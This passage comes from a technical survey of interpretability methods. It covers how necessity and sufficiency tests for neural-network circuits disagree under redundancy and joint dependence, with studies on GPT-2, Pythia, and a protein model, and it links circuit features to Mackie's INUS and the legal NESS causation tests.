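Oskin also repeated the search from random starting components. It succeeded about as often as before (85% of predictions compared with 89%) and found sets of the same median size, six in this sample. But the sets were often different, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.31. This is the number of components the sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one set. For comparison, two sets of six that share three components have an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33.

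Random sets of the same sizes had an overlap of 0.0004, so the searches were finding some of the same structure. But a fifth of the pairs had no components in common. For those predictions, the model has at least two separate sets that can each produce the token alone, and any blocking set must include at least one component from each.

Mahdavi and colleagues studied alternative sets in the fly walking model more closely. They started from a published circuit of 148 neurons. Of these, 145 are the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons, which every circuit had to include. The other three are interneurons, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. Removing any one of these three stopped the walking rhythm in all 32 test runs, each with slightly different model parameters.

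The circuit is not the only one of its size. Some searches returned a set with neuron 86 in place of 1167, and another found a set of 149 neurons that also lacked 1167. The table shows how much of the rhythm score each set lost on average.

| Set | Average loss | Sufficient at a tolerance of 0.05? | Sufficient at 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron 86 instead of 1167 | 0.078 | No | Yes |
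| Alternative with 149 neurons | 0.090 | No | Yes |
| Published circuit without 1167 | 0.912 | No | No |

At the strict tolerance, the published circuit is the smallest sufficient set that Mahdavi and colleagues found. At the looser tolerance, there are at least three sufficient sets of almost the same size. The number of sufficient sets therefore depends on the tolerance, which the researcher chooses. Mahdavi and colleagues can't rule out other sufficient sets at the strict tolerance, since there are nearly 15 billion ways to choose three interneurons from the 4,459 available.

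Neuron 1167 also shows how easily local minimality can be mistaken for necessity. The neuron is necessary within the published circuit, where nothing can replace it. But the complete model also contains neuron 86, and at the looser tolerance some sufficient sets don't include 1167. Testing whether the model needs 1167 requires removing it from the complete model.

The circuit a method finds can also vary with the examples used to define the behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that a gradient-based method found. Such changes don't necessarily mean that the model has several sufficient sets, because a method with few examples may choose different components by chance.

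To reduce this variation, Anani and colleagues run a circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the neurons it selects consistently. They prove that, with high confidence, these neurons would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples. In image classifiers, the resulting circuits had up to 45% fewer neurons than ordinary ones and up to 91% higher accuracy.

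This kind of voting can fail when components are interchangeable. In the network y = A AND (B OR D), suppose half the runs return {A, B} and half return {A, D}. A is in every circuit, but B and D are each in only half, so the vote would keep only A, which is stable but not sufficient.

### What a minimal set explains if another exists

If {A, B} is a minimal sufficient set, then A and B together can produce the behaviour when everything else is at its reference value, and neither can do so alone. This remains true if {A, D} is also sufficient, but a researcher can't then conclude that the intact model relies on B rather than D. B and D may both contribute on every input, or only one of them may contribute.

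The test can even activate the mechanism it finds. Suppose the intact model uses D, and B is a backup that starts contributing when D is ablated. Testing {A, B} means ablating D, so B starts contributing and the set passes. The set is minimal, but it describes how the model works after the ablation. To find out which set the model normally uses, the researcher also has to measure how much B and D contribute in the intact model.

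Some conclusions require knowing every minimal sufficient set. In a monotone network, a component is necessary exactly when it is in every sufficient set, so finding one sufficient set without it shows that it is not necessary. A component that is in some minimal sufficient sets but not others is replaceable rather than irrelevant, and one proposed definition of a feature depends on this distinction.

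Listing the family may be impractical. Suppose a behaviour needs ten steps, and two interchangeable components can perform each step. A minimal sufficient set contains one component for each step, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Two chosen at random share five components on average, which gives an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. This is close to Oskin's figure, so a low overlap doesn't have to mean that the model has entirely different mechanisms. (It wouldn't explain why a fifth of Oskin's pairs shared nothing, since only one pair in 1,024 would do so in this example.)

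The minimal blocking sets describe the same network much more briefly. There are only ten, one for each step, and each contains the two components that can replace each other. A researcher could find all ten by removing each of the 190 possible pairs in turn from the full network. Oskin's model has about a billion pairs, so the researcher would first need other evidence of which components might be interchangeable.

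## Where sufficiency and necessity disagree in trained models

Testing every pair of components in a large model takes too long, but two faster measurements, denoising and noising, can suggest which components are interchangeable. A component in an OR gate has a large effect under denoising and almost none under noising. Chen and colleagues use this difference to sort the edges of a circuit into gates.

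Redundancy is one of several reasons the two tests disagree in trained models. A component may also work only together with others, serve every task rather than just the one under study, or appear important because of the reference value.

### Sorting edges into gates

Besides AND and OR gates, Chen and colleagues define an ADDER gate, whose output is the sum of separate contributions from its inputs. Suppose A₁ contributes 1 and A₂ contributes 1.5. Corrupting A₁ in a clean run (noising) lowers the output from 2.5 to 1.5, and restoring A₁ in a corrupted run (denoising) raises it from 0 to 1. Both methods therefore detect A₁, and they detect A₂ in the same way.

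To sort the edges, they find one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

The labels were tested on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component, and the results matched what the labels predict. With AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, because the first removal had already disabled the gate. With OR edges, removing one did little damage. With ADDER edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

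But the rule assumes that a search finds either all of a gate's inputs or none of them. Chen and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads each output 1. If x is the sum of their outputs, the next step computes

AND: ReLU(x − 1), OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The table shows how many inputs three kinds of search find. All three find both inputs to an ADDER gate in either direction.

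| Search method | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy deletion of edges | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned mask over edges | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient estimate for each edge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Greedy deletion with noising finds one OR input because it leaves each deleted edge corrupted. After the search deletes A₁, the gate depends on A₂, so the search keeps A₂. A gradient estimate instead measures each edge's effect with all the others intact. The OR function is flat at x = 2, so both inputs get a score of 0.

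The sorting rule therefore works for gradient estimates but can mislabel edges found by the other two methods. In the OR gate, greedy deletion finds only A₂ by noising but finds both inputs by denoising. The rule then correctly labels A₁ as OR but mislabels A₂ as ADDER, although the two inputs are interchangeable.

The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the rule labels them AND. If the denoising circuit is larger, the rule labels the extra ADDER edges OR. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found the fewest signs of mislabelling when the sizes were about equal. They therefore use equal sizes throughout. This is a practical choice, since a network need not have as many AND edges as OR edges.

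They also say that AND, OR and ADDER gates can represent any circuit. That is too strong, because switching on an input never lowers the output of any of these gates. It can lower the output of the XOR network from the discussion of minimality, and a head that lowers the logit of the correct name has, in effect, the same behavior.

### The gates in the IOI circuit

In GPT-2 small, the gates mostly fit what researchers already knew about the IOI heads. The AND gates tend to combine heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needs input both from heads that detect a repeated name and from heads that record which token came before each token.

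The OR gates almost always combine heads with the same role. Each head that steers attention away from the repeated name receives input from several induction heads, and each backup name-mover receives input from several of these steering heads. The circuit is therefore redundant at several stages, not only among the name-movers at the end.

The three name-movers feed the output through an ADDER gate, even though ablating all three barely lowers the logit difference. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues intervene on edges. Corrupting the edge from a name-mover to the logits leaves its edges to later heads intact, so those heads receive their usual input and don't compensate. Ablating the whole head also changes the input to later heads, so they can compensate. The same heads can therefore look additive in an edge test and redundant in a component test.

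Counts of AND, OR and ADDER edges don't establish how much of a circuit is redundant, because the proportions depend on the search method as well as on the network. Greedy deletion found roughly equal numbers of the three types, while gradient estimates and learned masks found far fewer OR edges. Learned masks also found few AND edges, perhaps because they divide a gate's effect among its inputs and so undervalue each one.

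### Searching for one circuit that passes both tests

A search can also demand both properties from the start. For a circuit C of limited size, Chen and colleagues minimise

D(clean output, output with only C clean) + D(corrupted output, output with only C corrupted),

where D measures the difference between two outputs. The first term is the keep-only test. In the second term, C is corrupted and everything else is clean, so the output stays corrupted only if the rest of the network can't produce the behaviour without C. This is the removal test.

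When the circuit has to be small, minimizing only the sufficiency term leaves out the backup inputs to OR gates, and minimizing only the necessity term leaves out all but one input to each AND gate. Both terms reach their minimum only when the circuit contains every input to both kinds of gate.

They added this objective to all three search methods. Greedy deletion now keeps an edge if its combined effect in the two directions exceeds a threshold. For learned masks, they trained a separate mask for each term and averaged the two, because training on both terms at once can make the gradients interfere.

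The comparison used circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks in GPT-2 small: IOI, completing a span of years with a later year, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject ("Many girls insulted themselves"). Removing a circuit found with both terms damaged performance more than removing one found by noising alone. The gap was largest for gradient estimates, as expected from the toy gates, because noising with that method misses OR gates entirely.

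Circuits found with both terms also varied less from run to run than those found by noising alone. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. On IOI, with 5,000 edges and greedy deletion, using both terms reduced this count by an average of 127 edges. The reduction was 510 edges for learned masks and 15 for gradient estimates. These reductions are modest for circuits of 5,000 edges, but they would be expected if the search no longer depended on arbitrary choices between interchangeable edges.

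Circuits found with both the noising and denoising terms were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, and circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful. Gradient estimates were an exception, since adding the denoising term made those circuits more faithful. Chen and colleagues regard the lack of overall improvement as a limitation and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. But the comparison held the number of edges fixed, so the combined circuits included redundant edges without becoming less faithful, which is useful if the goal is to find everything that can produce the behaviour.

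### Twenty necessary connections in a large circuit

A circuit that passes both tests may still contain parts that behave very differently. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" is likely to be followed by a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" is likely to be followed by something like "storm". They found that a handful of connections was necessary, but only a far larger set was sufficient.

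The two prompts in a pair differ only in the verb. Punzo and colleagues measured the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns. They kept the pairs for which a model gave the higher average logit to nouns for people after one verb and to inanimate nouns after the other, between 45% and 50% of 9,532 pairs. They then ranked the connections between components with a gradient-based method and looked for the smallest number of connections that recovered at least 85% of the difference when restored in the corrupted run.

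For the necessity test, they corrupted the highest-ranked connections in the clean run. They compared the top 20 with other sets of 20. Some of these sets were consecutive in the ranking, and 100 sets were drawn at random from the connections ranked 21 to 200. The last column of the table gives the most damaging of these other sets.

| Model | Connections in the sufficient circuit | Its faithfulness | Faithfulness after removing the top 20 | After removing another 20 |
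|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

The sufficient circuits contain 1.7% of all connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. But removing 20 connections is enough to destroy the behaviour in all four.

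Joint dependence explains this better than redundancy does. All the information that distinguishes the two prompts enters at the verb. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first-layer MLP block, and in all four models the verb's representation already separates the two kinds of verb before that layer. The first MLP block adds little to the logits directly compared with later MLP blocks. If the top 20 connections carry most of the information out of the verb's embedding, everything later depends on them, but they are not sufficient because many later connections are needed to turn that information into a preference for one kind of noun.

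Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit by removing the selected connections and repeating the search. After they removed the whole circuit, no new circuit had a faithfulness above 0.0005. After they removed only the top 20 connections, the best new circuits reached 0.024, 0.033, 0.056 and 0.016 in the four models.

Punzo and colleagues take this as further evidence of necessity, but it adds little to the removal test. The values are almost the same as those for everything that remained after the top 20 were removed. That whole remainder recovers only 5.6% of the behaviour, so a smaller part of it could recover much more only if other parts were counteracting it. They note that a backup spread over many connections, or one that a different objective would reveal, could still exist.

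Whether the circuits were sufficient also depended on the prompts. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the nouns, the full models gave the right kind of noun 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits did so only 5% to 52% of the time. When they changed only the sentences, three of the four circuits still scored at least 70%. So a circuit may be sufficient for one version of the task but lack parts that another version needs.

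The control sets show that these 20 connections matter more than others for this task, but not whether they matter just as much for other tasks. Any task that depends on the verb might need information about the verb to leave the embedding through these same connections.

### Necessary for every task

Li and Subramani tested circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. For each example, they selected the top 10% of components, and they defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then compared how much accuracy on a task fell after ablating the task's own circuit and after ablating another task's circuit, and they call the difference the specificity gap. Ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own.

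The result depended heavily on the size of the components. The table gives the figures for two attribution methods. Reuse is the median share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.

| Components | Reuse, first method | Reuse, second method | Specificity gap, first method | Specificity gap, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
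| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

General-purpose components explain the small gaps in the first row. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens the task required.

To look for components more specific to a task, Li and Subramani took the components selected in every example and split each pair of circuits into shared components and those found in only one circuit. On every task except addition, ablating the shared components did the most damage. Ablating the components exclusive to a task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as its own. For addition, however, ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So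 whole heads and MLP blocks can sometimes be specific to a task, but a necessity test on that task alone isn't enough to identify them.

The choice of reference value is a less likely explanation. The main experiments used zeros, but Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with averages.

Adding a sufficiency test would not solve the problem either. If every task needs a particular MLP block, a circuit for one task will fail the keep-only test without that block. General-purpose components can therefore pass both tests, and researchers have to measure their effects on other tasks to recognise them.

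Circuits made of smaller components are more specific, but they overlap much less across examples of the same task. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse features behaved much like neurons. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and only slightly more of them recurred across examples. A circuit made of neurons or features may explain one prompt well without describing how the model performs the task in general.

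IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits because ablating its circuit did not lower accuracy on the task. This fits the earlier finding that attention heads perform most of the computation for IOI. An attribution method will always rank some neurons highest, even on a task that barely depends on them.

### Different circuits that pass both tests

More than one circuit can pass both tests. In the network A AND (B OR D), the circuits {A, B} and {A, D} both have perfect faithfulness and removal scores, although they share only A.

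Bayat Makou and colleagues found many such circuits in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers grouped the words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They took three samples of words for each condition and greedily deleted edges, which gave 75 circuits.

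These circuits did well on both tests. In the four larger models, each circuit alone kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most one correct answer out of 225 in the other six. But the circuits often shared fewer than half of their combined edges.

| Model | Edges kept on average | Overlap of two circuits from the same band | Overlap of two circuits from different bands |
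|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. But repeating the search within one band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band did, so the difference in overlap is only weak evidence that the models have separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

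To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues grouped edges by the number of conditions in which they appeared. On their own, edges found in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the circuits' accuracy, with less recovered in larger models, and edges found in only one condition recovered none. The larger set of edges found in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

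They then added the edges found in only one band to the edges common to all five conditions. These extra edges helped with words from other bands 81% to 97% as much as with words from their own band, and only 1–2% of them turned up in all three runs for their band. Both results make it unlikely that the edges are specialised.

These results are consistent with redundancy, where the model has several routes for part of the computation and a search that deletes edges one at a time keeps only some of them. Each circuit can still get a perfect removal score because it also includes edges that all the routes need, like A in the small network.

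The extra edges still helped their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This may be due to the reference value, since the original test replaced missing activations with values from a corrupted prompt whose words came from the same band. When zeros were used instead, the advantage fell to at most 0.012 in every model and sometimes changed sign. Zeros also reduced the accuracy of some larger models to near chance, which could hide a real difference. But with average values, which did less damage, the advantage was still not significant.

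Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or use a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the method found circuits that differed in both function and structure. In the Pythia models, the method could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 0.013 to 0.026, so a smaller specialisation remains possible.

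How each circuit was run mattered more than the frequency band. One version of the keep-only test preserved only the selected edges. Another preserved every outgoing edge from any component with at least one selected edge, which raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Under this looser test, nearly all the circuits could seem sufficient because the extra edges supplied what a particular circuit lacked.

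### How a protein model starts a protein

Joint dependence and redundancy can occur in the same circuit. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer with 8 million parameters that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins. Cells usually begin a protein with the amino acid methionine. When the first amino acid was hidden, the model ranked methionine as the most likely for 57 of 63 test sequences, including random ones, and for most of 500 natural proteins that begin with a different amino acid.

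Jedryszek and Crook first zeroed outputs at the hidden position only. Zeroing the attention output of layer 6 ended the methionine prediction in 91% of sequences, and zeroing only head 8 of that layer ended it in about 65%. No other layer's attention or MLP block had a comparable effect. A necessity test would therefore single out head 8 of layer 6.

That head was far from sufficient. The table shows how often methionine came first when they kept only the layer 6 head, only a head in layer 1, or both.

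| What they kept | Methionine predicted |
|---|---|
| Layer 6 head | 5% |
| Layer 1 head | 50% |
| Both, with their outputs added separately | 15% |
| Both, with the layer 1 head feeding the layer 6 head | 100% |

The last two rows show joint dependence. The layer 6 head reads a signal stored at the beginning-of-sequence marker, but it attends to that marker only if its query contains the right positional information. The layer 1 head helps build that query, so it has to run first and pass on its output.

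Yet removing the attention output of layer 1 from the full model did not cause widespread failure. Several heads in earlier layers help build the query, and they can largely replace one another. When Jedryszek and Crook removed the information that a whole group of these heads takes from the marker, the prediction rate fell only from 100% to 82.5%. When they removed it from the layer 6 head as well, the rate fell to 1.8%.

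The same group looked essential in another experiment. The model represents position by rotating the vectors that its heads compare. Applying the first position's rotation to the selected heads at internal positions made the model predict methionine at 79.3% of those positions, where it normally never does. Removing the marker's information from the earlier heads reduced this to 1.8%. The earlier heads are mostly redundant at the real first position because other parts of the network also indicate that this is the start. At an internal position, only the altered heads give that signal, so the effect depends on them.

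The minimal circuit also changed with the scope of the ablation. When Jedryszek and Crook applied zero ablation only at the hidden position, two heads were enough. When they applied it at every position, the most common minimal set was the MLP blocks of layers 1, 2 and 4 together with the attention of layer 6. The MLP blocks prepare the signal stored at the marker, where the narrower ablation had left them intact. The two-head circuit was therefore sufficient only when the rest of the network could still process the marker.

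Within this larger circuit, the model always predicted methionine when the MLP blocks worked at both the marker and the hidden position, and never when they worked at only one. This is another AND gate, and a search confined to the hidden position could not have found it.

Jedryszek and Crook then tested whether the isolated circuit also predicts methionine where it shouldn't, a check that most studies of sufficiency leave out. The full model never predicted methionine at internal positions, but the circuit did so 41% of the time. The circuit was therefore sufficient to produce the prediction but not to restrict it to the right place. In the full model, other parts of the network raise the scores of competing amino acids at internal positions and outweigh the methionine signal.

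The positional rotation had a similar double role. Without it, the isolated circuit predicted methionine at every position, but the full model still didn't predict it at internal positions because the competing signals were enough to prevent this. A necessity test on the full model would therefore not have shown that the rotation also helps suppress methionine at those positions. The keep-only test showed this by removing the competing signals.

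The layer 6 head is sufficient for predicting methionine only if the context doesn't favour another amino acid too strongly. The six test sequences on which the model did not predict methionine each repeated a single amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook copied the head's activation from sequences where the prediction succeeded into sequences of this kind, but this never restored the methionine prediction. All these ablations replaced activations with zeros, so other replacement values might change the exact percentages.

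### Models built for small circuits

Changing how the model is trained can also bring the two tests closer together. Korznikov and colleagues did this with the sparse transformer that completed the sentence about hungry Jack. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95.

This design may help because only eight neurons are active in each MLP layer, which leaves few to duplicate the work of those in the circuit. Backups are still possible, because removing one active neuron can allow another to take its place among the eight. The high success rate in the further examples is for sufficiency, and each circuit covers a single prediction. To show that sparse training brings the two tests into agreement, researchers would also need low removal scores across many prompts and a comparison with an ordinary model that performs equally well.

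## Defining a feature as a necessary part of a sufficient set

Researchers call a unit of a network's representation a feature because they assign it a role in some behaviour, so they need a criterion for that role. When removing and inserting a unit give conflicting results, whether it counts as a feature depends on the criterion. The criterion could require the unit to be necessary on its own, sufficient on its own, or both. It could instead require the unit to belong to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set.

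The table applies these criteria to three small networks. Each network also has an idle component E, which no criterion selects.

| Criterion | A AND B | A OR B | A AND (B OR D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary alone | A, B | None | A |
| Sufficient alone | None | A, B | None |
| Both | None | None | None |
| Either | A, B | A, B | A |
| In some minimal sufficient set | A, B | A, B | A, B, D |

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends accepting components that pass either the sufficiency test or the necessity test. This works for the two simple gates but misses B and D in the third network. Neither is necessary, because each can replace the other, and neither is sufficient, because both need A. Only the criterion of being a necessary part of a sufficient set selects every component that can affect the output.

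### Mackie's INUS condition

Philosophers and lawyers worked out this criterion before anyone applied it to neural networks. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considered a house fire that experts attribute to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit was sufficient together with the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, and those two conditions would not have been sufficient without it.

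Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, C is an INUS condition of an outcome P if P occurs exactly when

(C AND X) OR Y

is true. Here C AND X is a minimal sufficient condition, Y stands for all the other minimal sufficient conditions, and neither C nor X is sufficient alone.

The third network fits this form, because A AND (B OR D) is the same as (A AND B) OR (A AND D). For B, X is A and Y is A AND D. A is also an INUS condition even though it is necessary, because Mackie allows an INUS condition to appear in every minimal sufficient condition. In an OR gate, A is sufficient on its own, so it is not an INUS condition. Mackie's broader phrase "at least an inus condition" covers this case, and it corresponds to the last row of the table.

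"Necessary" has a weak sense here. B is necessary within the set {A, B} because A alone is not sufficient, but D could replace B.

Mackie's sufficient conditions can include absences, such as the missing sprinkler. This matters for components that oppose the right answer. In the earlier network, two components each add x to the output and a third subtracts x. There are two minimal sufficient sets, each containing just one of the positive components. A definition based on sets of working components therefore leaves out the subtracting component, even though removing it from the intact network doubles the output. If a condition can also specify that a component is inactive, the output is x under three minimal conditions, each of which specifies the state of all three components.

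### What the definition takes as given

Mackie also argued that causes are relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which the outcome sometimes occurs and sometimes does not. Suppose a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation. The radiation may explain why he has cancer now but did not have it earlier, but it can't explain why he developed cancer when other men with the same exposure did not.

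In a patching experiment, the prompts and reference values determine the field. Anything that stays the same in both runs belongs to the field and cannot count as a cause. Wang and colleagues used averages that preserved the information that a name should come next. This made the information part of the field, so their test could not identify the components that produce it.

The researcher also chooses the outcome. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. A unit can therefore help produce an intermediate feature without measurably affecting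 the final output.

This is possible because causal dependence isn't always transitive. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder does not save the hiker.

Finally, applying the definition requires a list of candidate units. A network's architecture fixes the list of attention heads, but directions can be chosen in many ways. Suppose an activation is (0, 1), later layers use only the second number, and the behaviour requires that number to be at least 0.8. If the candidate directions are the two axes, only the second axis qualifies. If they are the two diagonals, each supplies half of the second number, so both are needed and both qualify. The definition can therefore be used to test the members of a dictionary of features, but not to show that the dictionary is the right one.

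### The NESS test in law

Courts often decide whether conduct caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for that conduct. Like other removal tests, this "but-for" test fails when each of two acts would have caused the harm on its own. Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) proposed defining a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to Mackie and to the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, whose test was largely the same.

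Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, distinguish strong from weak necessity. The but-for test requires strong necessity, meaning that a cause must be necessary in the actual circumstances, while NESS requires only weak necessity, meaning that it must be necessary within some sufficient set.

Suppose that a behaviour occurs when at least three of five components are active, and that all five are active. Removing any one or two of them has no effect on the behaviour, and no component is sufficient alone. But any three components form a minimal sufficient set, and each component is in six of the ten such sets, so all five pass the NESS test.

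### Necessary and relevant

Researchers who study formal explanations of classifiers apply the same distinction to inputs. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it is in at least one sufficient reason and necessary if it is in all of them.

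One of their examples is a decision tree that recommends films. Its prediction for a 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85 has two sufficient reasons: duration with rating, and duration with year. Duration is in both, so it is necessary, like A in the third network. Rating and year are each in only one, so they are relevant but not necessary, like B and D. Whether the film is historical is in neither, so it is irrelevant to this prediction, like E.

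They also call an input useful if changing it would alter the prediction in at least one case. A useful input can be irrelevant to a particular prediction. In another of their examples, the sufficient reasons for one prediction are {x₂, x₃} and {x₂, x₄}. Neither contains x₅, but x₅ affects the prediction in other cases. Similarly, a component that has no role on one prompt may have one on another, so a claim that something is a feature should specify the prompts.

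Testing necessity takes much less computation than testing relevance. An input is in every sufficient reason exactly when all the other inputs together fail to guarantee the prediction. If the inputs are yes-or-no values, the researcher can check this by flipping only that input and running the classifier once more. Testing relevance can require a search through combinations of inputs. Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out that testing relevance is hard in general, which is why most work on it concerns simple models such as decision trees.

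The same applies to components. Testing whether one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is necessary takes one ablation, but there are 2¹⁴³ combinations of other heads in which it might matter. In a monotone network, where adding components never makes a sufficient set insufficient, a single combination K can prove that a head is relevant. If the behaviour is absent with K alone and present with K and the head, then K and the head together contain a minimal sufficient set. That set must include the head, since otherwise K would be sufficient alone. Relevance is therefore easy to confirm with the right combination but hard to rule out. Conditional co-ablation, the method used to find backup heads, tests the head in one promising combination, which is the network without its primary heads.

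### The same components from either side

In a monotone network, a definition based on removal selects the same components as this one, which is based on sufficiency. A component is in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it is in some minimal blocking set, meaning a group whose removal ends the behaviour and that contains no smaller group whose removal would also end it.

To see why, let S be a minimal sufficient set that contains the component c. S is not sufficient without c, so removing c and everything outside S ends the behaviour. The removed components therefore contain a minimal blocking set T. Every blocking set shares a component with every sufficient set, so T shares one with S. The only member of S that was removed is c, so c is in T. The same argument with blocking and sufficient sets swapped proves the converse.

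For B in the third network, S is {A, B}. Removing B and everything outside S (D and E) ends the behaviour. The minimal blocking set within {B, D, E} is {B, D}, which includes B.

A researcher can therefore show that a component has a role by finding either kind of set.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Belonging to a minimal sufficient set shows that a component can matter but not how often it does. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, defined two probabilities that measure this. Let C be 1 when a component is active and 0 when it is not, and let Y be 1 when the behaviour occurs. Write Y(C = 0) for the value Y would have had if someone had switched the component off. Then

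probability of necessity = P(Y(C = 0) = 0, given C = 1 and Y = 1)

probability of sufficiency = P(Y(C = 1) = 1, given C = 0 and Y = 0).

The probability of necessity is the share of cases in which switching the component off would have prevented the behaviour, counting only cases where the component was active and the behaviour occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the share of cases in which switching the component on would have produced the behaviour, counting only cases where the component was inactive and the behaviour did not occur.

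Suppose A, B and D are each active on half of all inputs, independently of one another.

| Component | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| D | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

When B is active and the behaviour occurs, A must also be active. B is then needed only if D is off, which is the case half the time. When B is off and the behaviour is absent, three combinations of A and D are equally likely. Switching B on produces the behaviour in only one of them, where A is active and D is off.

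These values depend on how often the components are on together. If B and D are always on or off together, B's probability of necessity falls to 0, because D is on whenever B is. B's probability of sufficiency rises to 1/2. The network and its minimal sufficient sets are the same in both cases, so a probability of necessity of 0 doesn't show that a component has no role.

### What patching can establish

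Because necessity concerns a specific input, Joshi and colleagues consider the common reading of noising as a test of necessity too strong. Their argument uses a ladder of three levels, also due to Pearl, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Evidence or question | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Association | An activation predicts refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer |
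| Intervention | Replacing the activation changes the refusal rate | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, would a different activation have led it to refuse? | The change would have caused refusal on this occasion |

Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. On this account, ablating a circuit supports a claim about the average effect of that particular ablation on the tested prompts.

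Average accuracy before and after an ablation does not determine how often the component was necessary in individual cases. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly, and 60 after the ablation of one component. If the ablation only did harm, the component was necessary for 20 of the 80 correct answers. But the ablation may also have corrected up to 20 of the original errors, in which case it spoiled up to 40 correct answers. The probability of necessity is therefore between 1/4 and 1/2, and the two averages cannot narrow it further.

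A researcher can resolve the uncertainty by running the network twice on the same prompt with only one activation changed. In medicine it would remain, because a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time. Mueller regards this control over networks as a good reason to keep using counterfactual methods in interpretability. In the example, the researcher only needs to compare the two answers to each prompt and count how many went from right to wrong.

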